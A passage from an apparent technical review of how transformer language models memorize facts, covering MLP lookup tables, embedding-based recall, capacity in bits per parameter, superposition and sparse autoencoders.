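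The team then considered whether the earlier of these layers scramble each name into a nearly random vector, so that people who share a first name no longer look alike, and later layers look up the scrambled version. The MLP outputs did lose 60 to 70 percent of the names' additive structure. But if the earlier layers only scrambled names, a probe could not find the sport until the lookup began, and the probe's accuracy instead rose from layer to layer. The model also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones as early as MLP 1.

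Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was partly interpretable. It separated baseball players from other athletes with a score of 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Ablating it raised the model's average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so it mattered, but many other neurons must have contributed too. It also fired on "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

Nanda and colleagues argue that we should expect such a result from memorization. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help one work out that George Brett played baseball, so there are no general intermediate steps for the network to compute or for researchers to find. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box that turns a name into a vector of attributes, and studying how later layers use that vector. In a later comment, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said they had moved him away from trying to fully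 reverse-engineer models. The study covered only one kind of fact, with three possible answers, but it traced that fact through the layers in unusual detail.

### Building an MLP that stores facts

Researchers at Stanford approached the problem from the other side, by choosing the weights of an MLP so that it stores a given list of facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, start from a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose that every input has a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere, and that the MLP should return 7 for (1, −1, 0) and 4 for (1, 0, −1). Take a gated neuron with ReLU as its gate function, and let

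*g* = (1, 0, 0) and *u* = (0, −7, −4)

The gate gives 1 for both inputs. The other match gives 7 for the first input and 4 for the second, as required. Two more neurons handle inputs whose 1 is in the second or third place, and their gates are zero for these two inputs. Together, the three neurons hold six entries. The gate selects a row of the table and the rest of the input selects the column, so no neuron stores only one fact.

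For ordinary inputs, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate vectors at random. Once the gates are fixed, the output depends linearly on the *u* vectors, so each stored number gives one linear equation. With *h* neurons and *d* dimensions, there are *h* × *d* unknowns. If there are at least as many unknowns as facts, the equations almost always have a solution.

A full answer vector has *d* numbers, so storing it this way would take about *d* weights per fact. The construction instead stores a short code for each answer and expands it to full length with a final matrix. Random compression roughly preserves dot products, so the right answer can still score highest even though the expanded vector is inexact. If the answer vectors aren't tightly clustered, the code's length need only grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. The MLP then needs on the order of *F* log *F* weights for *F*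 facts. No method can improve on this order if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because specifying one of *F* answers takes log₂ *F* bits per fact.

### The decoding margin

An MLP inside a transformer never receives a perfectly clean key, because attention mixes in something from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues therefore asked by how much the right answer wins. Let fact *t* have the input *q*ₜ and the answer vector *y*ₜ, and let *M* be the MLP. The decoding margin against a competing answer *y*ₛ is

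γ = *y*ₜ · *M*(*q*ₜ) − *y*ₛ · *M*(*q*ₜ)

In the two-pair example of the previous section, the scores were 1 and 0.6, so the margin was 0.4. An MLP stores all its facts if the smallest margin is above zero. But when Garcia and colleagues placed MLPs of increasing width behind a trained attention layer, the transformer's accuracy lagged until the smallest margin was well above zero.

Their own construction is close to the oldest memory in this story. Both sets of reading vectors are random, and each input *q* produces a row of *h* activations φ(*q*), which are the products of its two matches. The output matrix is a sum of outer products:

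*B* = Σₜ *y*ₜ φ(*q*ₜ)ᵀ

This is Kohonen's kind of memory with the neurons' activations as keys. For random inputs and suitable scaling, the previous section's estimate of interference carries over, except that each key now has *h* numbers while each answer vector still has *d*. The interference is therefore about √(*F*/(*hd*)), and allowing for the strongest competitor gives

smallest margin ≥ 1 − *C* √(*F* log *F* / (*hd*))

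with *C* a constant. The margin stays positive as long as the number of weights grows in proportion to *F* log *F*, so this simpler design also reaches the best possible order.

A refined version uses least squares to fit its weights to the particular facts. To store the same number of facts inside a transformer, it needs 15 to 63 times fewer weights than the earlier MLP construction by Nichani and colleagues. MLPs trained by gradient descent need even fewer, by a factor of up to three.

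### Swapping the facts

A transformer trained around a fixed MLP could bypass the MLP and memorize the facts in its attention weights. To test for this, Dugan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find a key among junk tokens and output the value paired with it, using an MLP that already stored the pairs. They then replaced the MLP with one that stored different pairs and, without further training, measured how often the transformer gave the new answers. This rate, which they called *fact-adaptive accuracy*, was more than 99 percent.

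In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues removed a transformer's residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP, and froze two of the attention matrices so that attention could not also store facts. They found that spreading out the answer vectors let an MLP hold more facts but made the MLP harder for the transformer to use. The outputs of the hard-to-use MLPs changed sharply with small changes in the input.

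The same replacement can update facts in simple text. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors, changed 10 percent of the facts, and swapped in a newly trained MLP. The swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of getting the changed facts right, keeping the others, and handling paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tried, scored 0.550. But the swap had the advantage of a complete list of what the old MLP stored, which no one has for a pretrained model.

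These constructions prove that one gated MLP can store facts at the best possible rate and that attention can retrieve them, but not that training arrives at the same design. Garcia and colleagues show that practically any MLP can be rewritten as a sum of outer products over its stored examples, after a correction for correlated activations. A result this general can't show how a particular MLP came to store its facts. The experiments also use a single layer and give the MLP one key per fact, whereas Pythia builds up its representation of an athlete's sport over several layers.

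The constructions help interpret the failure in Pythia. In the version with random reading vectors, what makes a neuron fire gives no information about which facts the layer stores, and each fact is spread across all the neurons' output weights. Someone who examined the layer neuron by neuron would find no more order than Nanda and colleagues did, even though the mechanism can be written in one line of algebra. The lack of readable neurons in Pythia's early MLPs is therefore not evidence against their being a lookup table.

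## Facts held in embeddings, and how much a network can hold

In the memories described so far, the vector for each subject is a fixed key, and the facts are stored in the weights that read it. But training also adjusts the embeddings. If a network has a single token for Merkel, that token's row in the embedding matrix could contain "German", and the later layers would only have to extract it.

### Answers inside the embedding

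Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out this alternative for *N* subjects and *R* relations. All the relations draw on the same pool of *N* possible answers, and within one relation no two subjects share an answer. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store all *N* × *R* facts with vectors of length

*d* = 6*R* log₂ *N* + 1

and an MLP whose width is also on the order of *R* log *N*. For 4,096 subjects and two relations, the formula gives 145 dimensions. Squaring the number of subjects, to nearly 17 million, only raises this to 289.

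The proof gives each possible answer a code of 6 log₂ *N* numbers, each 1 or −1. A code's dot product with itself is 6 log₂ *N*. The codes can be chosen so that no two different ones have a dot product above 4.5 log₂ *N*, so the right answer always scores highest. A subject's embedding consists of the codes for its *R* answers, one block after another. A relation's embedding contains only the relation's number, in a separate coordinate. Attention adds the two vectors, and the MLP keeps the block with that number and sets the others to zero.

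A small example shows the selection. Take two relations, birthplace (number 1) and place of work (number 2), and four cities with codes of two numbers each: Hamburg (−1, 1), Berlin (−1, −1), Paris (1, −1) and London (1, 1). Merkel was born in Hamburg and worked in Berlin, so the embeddings are

Merkel = (−1, 1, −1, −1, 0)
birthplace = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
place of work = (0, 0, 0, 0, 2)

For a question about her birthplace, attention produces the sum (−1, 1, −1, −1, 1). If *j* is the relation's number, the MLP turns each number *c* in block ℓ into

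ReLU(*c* − 2|*j* − ℓ|) − ReLU(−*c* − 2|*j* − ℓ|)

In block 1, *j* − ℓ is zero and the formula returns *c* unchanged. In block 2, the formula subtracts 2 from a number that is at most 1, so both ReLUs return zero. This leaves (−1, 1), which has a dot product of 2 with Hamburg's code, 0 with Berlin's and London's, and −2 with Paris's. If the last coordinate were 2, the same MLP would return Berlin.

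None of the MLP's weights depend on who Merkel is. Adding a person means adding a row to the embedding matrix, whereas a lookup table in the MLP would need new weights. The facts still take up space, because the embedding matrix has *N* rows of *d* numbers, or about 6 log₂ *N* numbers per fact. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of earlier constructions. Storing the facts in embeddings takes less computation, because a network reads only one row of the embedding matrix per token but has to multiply by every weight in the MLP.

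### Swapping the embeddings

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 random relations. They repeated the runs with the embeddings frozen at their random starting values as a control, the setting Nichani and colleagues analyzed. With 16 relations, networks with trainable embeddings memorized everything at 128 dimensions, while the control needed 512. In further runs with eight relations and up to 32,768 subjects, the required dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained, and as a power of that number when they were frozen.

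The next experiment tested whether the MLP had learned the facts or only how to select them. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the embedding of its answer. In networks with enough dimensions, these maps were almost perfect even for subjects left out of the fit. The researchers then drew a new set of random facts and replaced each subject's embedding with the shortest vector from which the maps would produce its new answers, keeping the rest of the network frozen. Without further training, the networks answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. Networks trained with frozen embeddings stayed near chance in the same test.

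Dugan and colleagues had changed a transformer's facts by replacing only its MLP. Here, replacing the embeddings had much the same effect. Which part holds the facts therefore depends on which parts training could change, and in an ordinary language model, training can change all of them.

Networks that are too small often confuse one fact about a subject with another. With 16 relations and only 48 dimensions, a network got 59 percent of the facts right. In 84 percent of its errors, it gave one of the same subject's other answers, such as the place of work instead of the birthplace. If the errors were random, this would happen in only 0.4 percent of them. The correct answer typically ranked third among the 4,096 candidates. These errors come from interference between blocks that have to share dimensions. In a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39 percent of the errors were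 of this kind.

### Traces in pretrained models

Real language models have many layers, and most names take up several tokens, so a person rarely has an embedding of their own. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked for the same structure at every layer of five pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the vector at the subject into the unembedding vector of the answer's first token, then tested the probe on other subjects. The probe scored 1 if the right token ranked first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. Facts about films were the hardest to decode, with a score of 0.44 at the best layer.

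The team had used a language model to compile these facts, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a human-curated collection of facts from Wikipedia. The probes ranked the right token first for 53 to 55 percent of the facts the models could answer. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 14 to 18 percent.

Part of this signal may come from the names themselves, since a first name often indicates a person's gender and can suggest their language. No one has yet run an equivalent of the swapping experiment on a pretrained model, so we don't know whether these models use the signal. The results do support the claim that the answers become easier to read from the subject's vector as it passes through the layers. If pretrained models use the mechanism in the theorem, they mostly build the necessary vector in those layers instead of reading it from the embedding matrix.

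Splitting names into several tokens seems to be one reason. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about real people, companies and films. When they used one token per word, the probes on the input embeddings ranked the right answer first for 71 percent of subjects. The figure rose above 97 percent when they gave each name a single token.

### Embeddings that reflect distance

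Learned embeddings can also contain information that no single training example supplied. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorize which nodes of a graph are neighbors. They contrast two ways of scoring whether *v* is a neighbor of *u*, where Φ stands for a node's embedding:

associative: Φ(*u*) · *W* Φ(*v*)
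geometric: Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

In the associative version, the embeddings are arbitrary keys and *W* is a sum of outer products, one for each link. The score is high only for pairs that appeared together in training. In the geometric version, the positions of the embeddings encode the links, and nodes a few links apart can end up with nearby embeddings even if they never appeared in the same example.

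Their main test used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from a root. The networks memorized the individual links and were also trained, on some of the paths, to name the first node after the root when given the last node. The researchers then tested them on the remaining paths. Accuracy was perfect on some graphs and far above chance on others, including graphs with up to 50,000 nodes.

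A lookup table would have to follow the path back link by link, making up to ten lookups in a single pass. The training never showed the networks these intermediate steps, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning such a chain should take time exponential in its length. When they froze the embeddings, the networks did fail. With learned embeddings, the first and last nodes of the same path lay closer together than nodes of different paths, so the network only had to choose the root's neighbor closest to the given node. This arrangement also appeared when the networks trained only on single links.

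Some linear algebra explains how single links can reveal distance. Let *A* be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbors and a 0 elsewhere. It can be written in terms of its eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors *e*ᵢ, and so can its powers:

*A*^ℓ = Σᵢ λᵢ^ℓ *e*ᵢ*e*ᵢᵀ

Each entry of *A*^ℓ, where *A* is the graph's adjacency matrix, counts the ℓ-step routes between two nodes. Taking this power also raises the eigenvalues to the power ℓ, which makes the largest ones dominate. Embeddings built mainly from the leading eigenvectors therefore reflect which nodes are connected by many short routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training pushes very simple two-layer networks toward these eigenvectors, even when the embeddings have far more dimensions than the graph requires.

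They could not explain why deeper networks learn this geometric arrangement. The same networks could store the links associatively, as a lookup table, when their embeddings were frozen. The associative memory also formed faster on small graphs, after two steps of gradient descent compared with about a hundred for the geometric one. Geometry doesn't save much space on sparse graphs either, because an associative memory needs at most twice as many bits.

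The evidence comes from artificial graphs and fairly small networks, and the transformers' embeddings were less orderly than those of the two-layer networks. The researchers conjecture that transformers mix both kinds of memory, and they accept that the associative account is sufficient for unrelated facts.

### Measuring bits per parameter

A network's weights have to contain enough information to tell its facts apart, however it arranges them. For example, a birthplace chosen at random from 200 cities carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Researchers measure capacity with random data because they know its total information *H* exactly and a network can't use general patterns to guess what it hasn't memorized.

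After training, they look at the probability *p* that the network assigns to each correct item. Someone with access to the network would need another −log₂ *p* bits to identify the item, so

stored bits = *H* − Σ (−log₂ *p*)

If the network gives the correct city a probability of 1/2, it has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the city. If it gives every city a probability of 1/200, it has stored none of them. The researchers enlarge the dataset until the number of stored bits stops growing, then divide that maximum by the number of parameters. The result is a lower bound on capacity per parameter, since better training might have stored more.

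Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and its wording varies each time it appears. The attributes and the pronoun together carry 47.6 bits per person. Learning which of 160 million possible names are in use adds a few more bits per person. The researchers counted the network's uncertainty only on names and attributes.

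When GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters were trained on each fact 1,000 times, their capacity peaked at 2 bits per parameter or slightly more, and no model exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits, a model with 100 million parameters can hold about 3.8 million of these biographies. Capacity hardly depended on depth or width. Models without any MLP layers also reached 2 bits per parameter, which fits the proof by Nichani and colleagues that attention weights can store facts. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

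Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random sequences instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. The networks had about 100,000 to 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps each. They stored small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the number of stored bits leveled off at about 3.6 per parameter. One network with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences' worth. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

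The two designs differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter to any one of them. The biographies vary in wording, so the network has to learn the language around the facts as well as the facts. A random sequence always appears in the same form, and all of it counts toward the measured capacity. The amount of repetition also differed: in a dataset of 100,000 random sequences, the network saw each one about 20,000 times during training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and another family of small transformers, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. These figures are therefore best read as results for particular data and training procedures, not as a constant of transformers.

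### Repetition and competition

How much a network stores depends heavily on how many times it sees each fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed networks each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to about 1. Differences between architectures also appeared. Models without MLPs stored over a third less than complete models, and models with gated MLPs stored less than those with ordinary MLPs, apparently because gated MLPs take longer to train.

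The experiment by Morris and colleagues shows a similar effect. They fixed the number of training steps, so each sequence appeared less often in training when the dataset was larger. With 8 million sequences, each shown about 256 times, one network stored only about 55 percent as much as it did with smaller datasets.

Other text in the training data can reduce how many useful facts a network stores, because both use the same weights. In another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies that were irrelevant to the test. The network's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when it saw each useful fact 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when it saw each one 1,000 times. Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography reduced the drop at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The network learned to prioritize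 the text after the token without being told what the token meant.

Researchers cannot count the bits in a real training set this way, but they can test models on facts that are hard to guess. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models on roughly 1,300 questions, from common knowledge to very obscure facts. The models had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of correct answers by about the same amount. This is compatible with capacity proportional to size, because obscure facts vastly outnumber well-known ones, so each further step toward obscure facts requires more storage.

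Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, although they do on reasoning tests. Li argues that better training can make a skill more compact, but the founding year of an obscure museum takes the same number of bits in any model. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar with invented biographies: the capacity of models that used only 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time fell by a factor of just 1.3.

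### The narrowest network for a list of facts

If a network holds a fixed number of bits per parameter, storing twice as many facts should take twice as many parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether earlier experiments trained their networks well enough to establish this. They note that a 2024 study of fact memorization showed its networks each fact 50 to 200 times, although the study's own analysis indicated that recall kept improving up to about 1,000 repetitions. They also object that Morris and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, and that both studies tuned few training settings.

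Their own experiment used between 45 and 49,920 random triples. There were three relations, every entity had its own token, and the network had to name the right object for every subject and relation. For each dataset, Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that got every fact right. They showed each fact up to 40,000 times and ran an automated search over settings such as the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. The required width *d* followed

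*d* = 2.756 ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09

where *N* is now the number of facts. For large datasets, doubling the number of facts adds about two dimensions. A statistical test rejected a power law, though only once the data included the larger datasets. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, width did grow as a power of *N*, with an exponent of about 0.75.

The number of facts memorized grew less than proportionally with the number of layers. At a width of 8, one layer memorized about 730 facts, two layers 1,580, four layers 2,560 and sixteen layers 4,850. All the networks had the same training budget, and the deeper ones used more of it before they converged, so longer training might bring the growth closer to proportional.

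### Where the bits are

A width that grows only logarithmically seems to contradict the finding of about 2 bits per parameter, but the two results count different things. The largest dataset has 49,920 facts, each with an object drawn at random from 16,640 entities. That comes to

49,920 × log₂ 16,640 ≈ 700,000 bits

and a network that gets every fact right must contain all of them. The narrowest successful network had 19 dimensions. Its embedding table has a row for each of the 16,640 entities and three relations, or 16,643 × 19 = 316,217 weights. The attention and MLP weights and the other small parts add up to 12*d*² + 15*d* = 4,617.

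These 4,617 weights can't hold the facts. Even if every one of them used all 32 bits of a standard number, they would contain only about 148,000 bits. At least 550,000 bits must therefore be in the embedding table, which is about 1.7 bits for each of its weights. The same calculation for smaller datasets shows how the table takes over (some widths are averages over three runs):

| Facts | Width | Embedding weights | Other weights | Bits in the data | Bits per weight, all weights |
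|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 60 | 183 | 176 | 0.7 |
| 780 | 9 | 2,367 | 1,107 | 6,257 | 1.8 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | about 29,900 | about 2,700 | 68,780 | 2.1 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 316,217 | 4,617 | 700,000 | 2.2 |

The logarithmic results from the theorem by Ravfogel and colleagues and the measurements by Basareh and colleagues concern the width of the network. The number of weights outside the embedding table is proportional to the square of the width, so it grows as (log *N*)². But the number of entities is a fixed fraction of the number of facts, so the embedding table, and with it the total number of weights, grows roughly as *N* log *N*. The information in the data grows at about the same rate, so the ratio of information to weights stays roughly constant. The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits are based on the total number of weights, including the embeddings.

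Basareh and colleagues used up to 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li and also measured 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets. Their criticism of earlier training budgets therefore matters for how wide a network has to be, but their results support the earlier figure for total capacity.

They also changed where the network stores the information by keeping the number of facts at 9,216 and varying the number of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, which means about 55,300 embedding weights and 522 others. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table had very few rows and the network needed a width of 45, which means 8,640 embedding weights and about 25,000 others. Each fact in the second dataset carries half as many bits because there are fewer objects to choose from. Capacity per parameter changes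 little, from 2.2 bits in the first network to 1.8 in the second, even though most of the second network's weights are outside the embedding table.

Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof that about √*N* parameters are enough to memorize *N* facts, but only if each parameter holds more digits as *N* grows. A million facts carry at least a million bits, so storing them in a thousand parameters would require a thousand bits in each. The experiments give no evidence that training can use parameters this way.

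Language models have a fixed vocabulary, so their embedding tables can't gain a row for each new person. In the biographies Allen-Zhu and Li used, names consisted of several ordinary tokens, and storing more people required more weights in the layers. In a one-layer network with a fixed vocabulary, the number of weights outside the table grows only with the square of the width, so for very large *N* the width would have to grow at least as fast as √*N*, rather than logarithmically.

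This limits what the geometric account can explain in a language model. A name like "Michael Jordan" has no embedding of its own in Pythia, so MLPs 2 to 6 have to construct a vector that encodes his sport. Even if that vector is a sum of attributes from which later layers select one, the weights that build it must still store the link between his name and basketball.

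## Many concepts sharing the same neurons

If a network describes Michael Jordan by adding up attributes, it must be able to represent many attributes in one vector. The residual stream of GPT-2's largest version has 1,600 dimensions, but text can be about far more than 1,600 things. A feature is a property that a network represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If these directions were all at right angles to each other, a network could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions or neurons by using directions that overlap slightly.

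The hypothesis also seemed to explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One example is the Pythia neuron that responded both to baseball players and to the word "External" in "External links". If features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to represent more than one feature. Since October 2026, researchers have publicly debated whether this explanation is right.

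### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. The input *x* is a list of *n* feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to recover the original:

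*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, so *W*ᵀ*W* contains the dot products between all pairs of directions. Training minimizes the squared errors, weighted by the importance *I* of each feature:

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, representing more than *m* features never lowers the loss. With it, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are (how often they are zero). Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the others. When features were zero 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

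An even smaller case, with two features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. The features have directions 1 and −1. If only the first is active, with value 0.7, then *h* is 0.7 and the outputs before the ReLU are 0.7 and −0.7. The ReLU sets the negative output to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. It makes an error only when both features are active and partly cancel.

Let *p* be the probability that a feature is active. For two equally important features, the average loss is

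*p*²/3 if they share the dimension, and
*p*/3 − *p*²/4 if one has it to itself and the network always guesses the other's average.

Sharing gives a lower loss whenever *p*, the probability that a feature is active, is below 4/7. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, sharing makes the loss about 19 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues saw similarly abrupt switches between strategies in trained networks when they varied the features' sparsity and importance.

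In a pentagon, each direction has two neighbors at 72 degrees and two others at 144 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 0.31 and −0.81, so an active feature adds a little to its neighbors' outputs and subtracts a lot from the other two. A negative bias can remove the small positive interference. Suppose that features are simply on (1) or off (0), that each direction has a dot product of 1.447 with itself, and that every bias is −0.447:

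| Features on | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before bias and ReLU | 1.447 | 0.447 | −1.171 | −1.171 | 0.447 |
| 1 | output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | before bias and ReLU | 0.276 | 0.894 | 0.276 | −0.724 | −0.724 |
| 1 and 3 | output | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is on, the network recovers it exactly. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the network outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, which is off. Such errors are rare if the features are sparse enough. If each of the five features is on 5 percent of the time, then 90 percent of the inputs with at least one feature on have exactly one on. The trained networks used a smaller bias than this example because their features could also be weakly active, and a large bias would erase weak activations.

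Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1, a feature in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and a feature in the pentagon gets 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for a triangle and 3/4 for a tetrahedron. The researchers suspected that at least some of this neatness was peculiar to their toy model. In this experiment, all features were equally common, equally important and independent of one another.

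Features in superposition resemble the overlapping keys of an associative memory. However, every pair stored in a matrix memory disturbs every lookup, whereas features interfere with one another only when they are active on the same input. The number of features a vector can represent can therefore grow exponentially with its length, as long as few of them are active at once.

### Computing in superposition

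A network also has to compute with its features. The neuron ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) from the athlete example computes a logical AND, and a layer of such neurons needs one for every name it recognizes. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked whether a layer could compute ANDs with fewer neurons. Their test case is the AND of every pair among *m* features, each on or off, which comes to 499,500 ANDs for 1,000 features.

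In one construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer detects whether two particular features are both on by averaging the activations of all the neurons that read both.

For example, suppose each of 10,000 neurons reads any given feature with a probability of 0.1. About 100 of them will read both "Michael" and "Jordan". If only these two features are on, all 100 output 1, so their average is 1. If the text is about Michael Smith instead, "Michael" and "Smith" are on and "Jordan" is off. About ten of the 100 neurons also read "Smith" and output 1, which makes the average 0.1 when it should be 0. If all three features are on, those ten output 2 and the average is 1.1. The layer needs only 10,000 neurons instead of 499,500, but nearly every answer is slightly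 wrong whenever other features are on.

Hänni and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of log *m*. It has to grow faster if the input features are themselves in superposition. The paper's theorem gives a growth rate of about √*m* for this case, while its abstract gives about *m*^(2/3), both ignoring logarithms. Small errors would build up from layer to layer, so the researchers added layers that push each value back toward 0 or 1. With these layers, a deep network with *d* neurons per layer can imitate a logical circuit about *d*^1.5 features wide.

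They also proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights, a suitable weighted sum of the neurons gives each pairwise AND to within a small error. Training might therefore find such solutions easily. Linear probe results also need careful interpretation, because a probe could find "Michael and Jordan" in a layer that never learned anything about either. Networks trained on this task may not use the sparse random subsets, since *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in its small trained networks.

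Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, set a limit on how far this can go. They considered networks that compute a chosen list of *m*′ ANDs, with both the inputs and the results in superposition. The weights have to specify which ANDs are on the list. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs to choose from, so each entry takes about 19 bits, and in general the list takes on the order of *m*′ log *m*′ bits. A layer with *n* neurons reading from *n* others has *n*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of

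*n*²/log *n*

features. This has the same form as the capacity of a linear associative memory, and for much the same reason. Hänni and colleagues could do better because they asked for every possible pair, which leaves nothing to specify, and because they did not require the results to fit back into a narrow layer.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit and makes no errors on sparse inputs. For most inputs, it sends the features needed for each result to a group of neurons called a channel, and the channels for different results overlap. They report that later work found the same technique in small trained networks. The design depends on sparsity, because allowing *v* features to be active at once multiplies the resources it needs by about *v* 2^*v* log *m*. Going from two active features to ten makes this factor 1,280 times larger.

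A layer can therefore represent exponentially many features but can compute only about as many as it has weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, researchers who want to interpret a network need to recover the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a second network trained on the first one's activations. In the form given by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, it turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations,

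*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

and then rebuilds the vector as *x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*. Each column *d*ᵢ of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. Training usually minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activations, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few features. The second term multiplies each activation by the length of *d*ᵢ because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making activations small and directions long.

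From 2023 on, this was the main method for finding features in language models. In its best-known result, which Adler and Shavit recount, researchers found about 12 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images and in text in several languages. The researchers thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger.

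The reconstruction is never perfect, partly because of the penalty. If *x* consists of a single feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*. This is smallest at *f* = 1 − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature. Arora and colleagues point out that the difference between *x* and *x̂* becomes an error term that nobody can interpret. An explanation of the model's behavior must either include this term or leave out part of what the model does.

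They also list two problems with the features. In splitting, one feature divides into several narrower ones. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for capital cities and another for Paris. Both should be active on the word "Paris", but the penalty on active features is smaller if the Paris direction also includes the capital-city direction, so that only one feature has to be active. The capital-city feature then stays inactive on "Paris" because of this penalty rather than anything in the original model.

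### Interference between weights

Superposition can also distort the connections between features, even if each feature is easy to interpret. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied this in very small networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) then found it in a one-layer transformer trained on real text, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream.

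In this model, the direct effect of the current token *t* on the logit of a possible next token *u* is the dot product of *t*'s embedding and *u*'s unembedding, which the researchers call a virtual weight. There are 4,096 × 4,096, or nearly 17 million, virtual weights, but they all come from two matrices containing only about 2 million numbers in total. Training therefore can't set them independently, and an adjustment that makes one pair of tokens more likely also changes the weights for many other pairs.

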